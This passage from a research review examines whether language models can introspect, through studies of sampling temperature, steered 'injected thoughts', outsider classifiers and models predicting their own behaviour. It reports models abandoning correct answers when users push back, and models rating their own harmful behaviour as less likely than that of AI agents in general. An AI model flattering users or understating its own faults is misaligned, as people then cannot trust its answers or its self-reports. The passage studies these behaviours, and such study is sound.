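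The finding rules out treating these models' answers about grammar as reports of their own probabilities. It is weaker evidence about what models could learn to do, because these models, unlike those of Binder and colleagues, had not been trained to report on themselves. Comparing a model with a near-twin is also a very demanding test. If two models have almost the same probabilities, a truthful report about one will be almost true of the other, which leaves little room for a self-advantage to show. The researchers partly addressed this by including strings of random words, on which models agree less, and still found no self-advantage.

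#### An outsider that sees only the text

In a later paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They compare self-reports that don't meet this definition to those of a patient who reads a thermometer and announces a fever. The patient's report is accurate, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

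Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and neither judgement was more accurate than chance.

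This rules out one earlier example of apparent introspection, but it provides little evidence about ratings. The sampling software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network has no direct record of the setting.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used an even simpler outsider, a classifier that sees only a basic encoding of the input. They re-examined experiments in which models had learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. In one, the labels described how strongly a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, competed with a false claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B had matched 46% of the labels for the remembered fact. A classifier given only an encoding of the two names "France" and "Rome" matched 50%. A model can therefore succeed in that experiment without any access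 to its internal state, by guessing the answer from the words.

Singh and colleagues also examined a test by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic that a model can't solve from its input alone. Researchers steer the model's activations towards a concept and ask whether it notices an injected "thought". Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept, but didn't steer its activations. The two open models that most clearly reproduced Lindsey's result often reported an injection in this condition too. They couldn't reliably tell the conditions apart even when they could choose a separate answer to report a manipulated prompt.

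These reports could therefore come from a general sense that something is unusual. The models may still be capable of introspection, and the Claude models in the original test might have done better, but noticing an injection is weak evidence that a model can explain a rating. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The final model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance, but a simple probe could find the disturbance with 37.2% accuracy even before the network had been trained. This is another reason for caution, because the task may only require a model to report a trace that is very easy to detect.

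#### Other models and AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked more broadly whether models can predict their own tendencies. Twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, estimated how often they would behave in certain ways across nine evaluations. For example, they estimated how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, in each of various school subjects. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

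| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
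| Average of other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking about AI in general worked as well as asking about the model itself. The comparison with other models' answers slightly favours those models over the target, because averaging several predictions removes noise. A comparison without that problem gave similar results. When the models had the exact questions, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Frontier models showed no clear improvement, although the data can't rule out a small one.

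The study shows that an accurate self-description isn't enough to conclude that a model knows itself, since the description may be accurate because most AI assistants behave that way. In at least some of the evaluations, though, the models did have something specific to know about themselves. In those on following policies as an agent, most of the measurable variation was specific to individual models.

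*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The favourable cases mostly involve a property of one short answer, or a preference the model acquired in recent training. A rationale for a rating, by contrast, is a claim about what influenced the answer, and the trained outsiders have usually done as well as the model itself on questions about influence.

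### Why a self-description can still be useful

Rationales can still improve a reader's predictions of a model's behaviour. If most models would raise their rating when a narrator blames bad luck outright, a model that predicts this about itself will usually be right, whatever the basis for its prediction. The lack of privileged access mainly means that the model's account of its own rating has no special authority, so a researcher can also ask another model to explain the rating and compare the two accounts.

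For a researcher who can rerun the model, a rationale is most useful as a list of experiments to try. The thorough automated investigations in *Would this change your answer?* cost about $1 to $2 each with a leading model, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one.

Self-descriptions matter more when researchers can't test the model's behaviour directly, for example because the model is no longer available or the situation is too complex to recreate. They can then check how well a reader predicts the model's behaviour from its explanations in similar cases that can be tested. That reader should be as capable as the people who will use the explanations. When *Would this change your answer?* trained models to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they made specific and confident predictions that were often wrong.

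The wording of the question also matters when it asks about undesirable behaviour. When models in Blandfort and Pawar's study had only a description of the situation, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those of AI agents in general. A model asked whether a narrator's ethnicity would affect its ratings may similarly understate the effect. It is better to ask how a capable AI assistant would behave, and better still to change the ethnicity in the post and compare the ratings.
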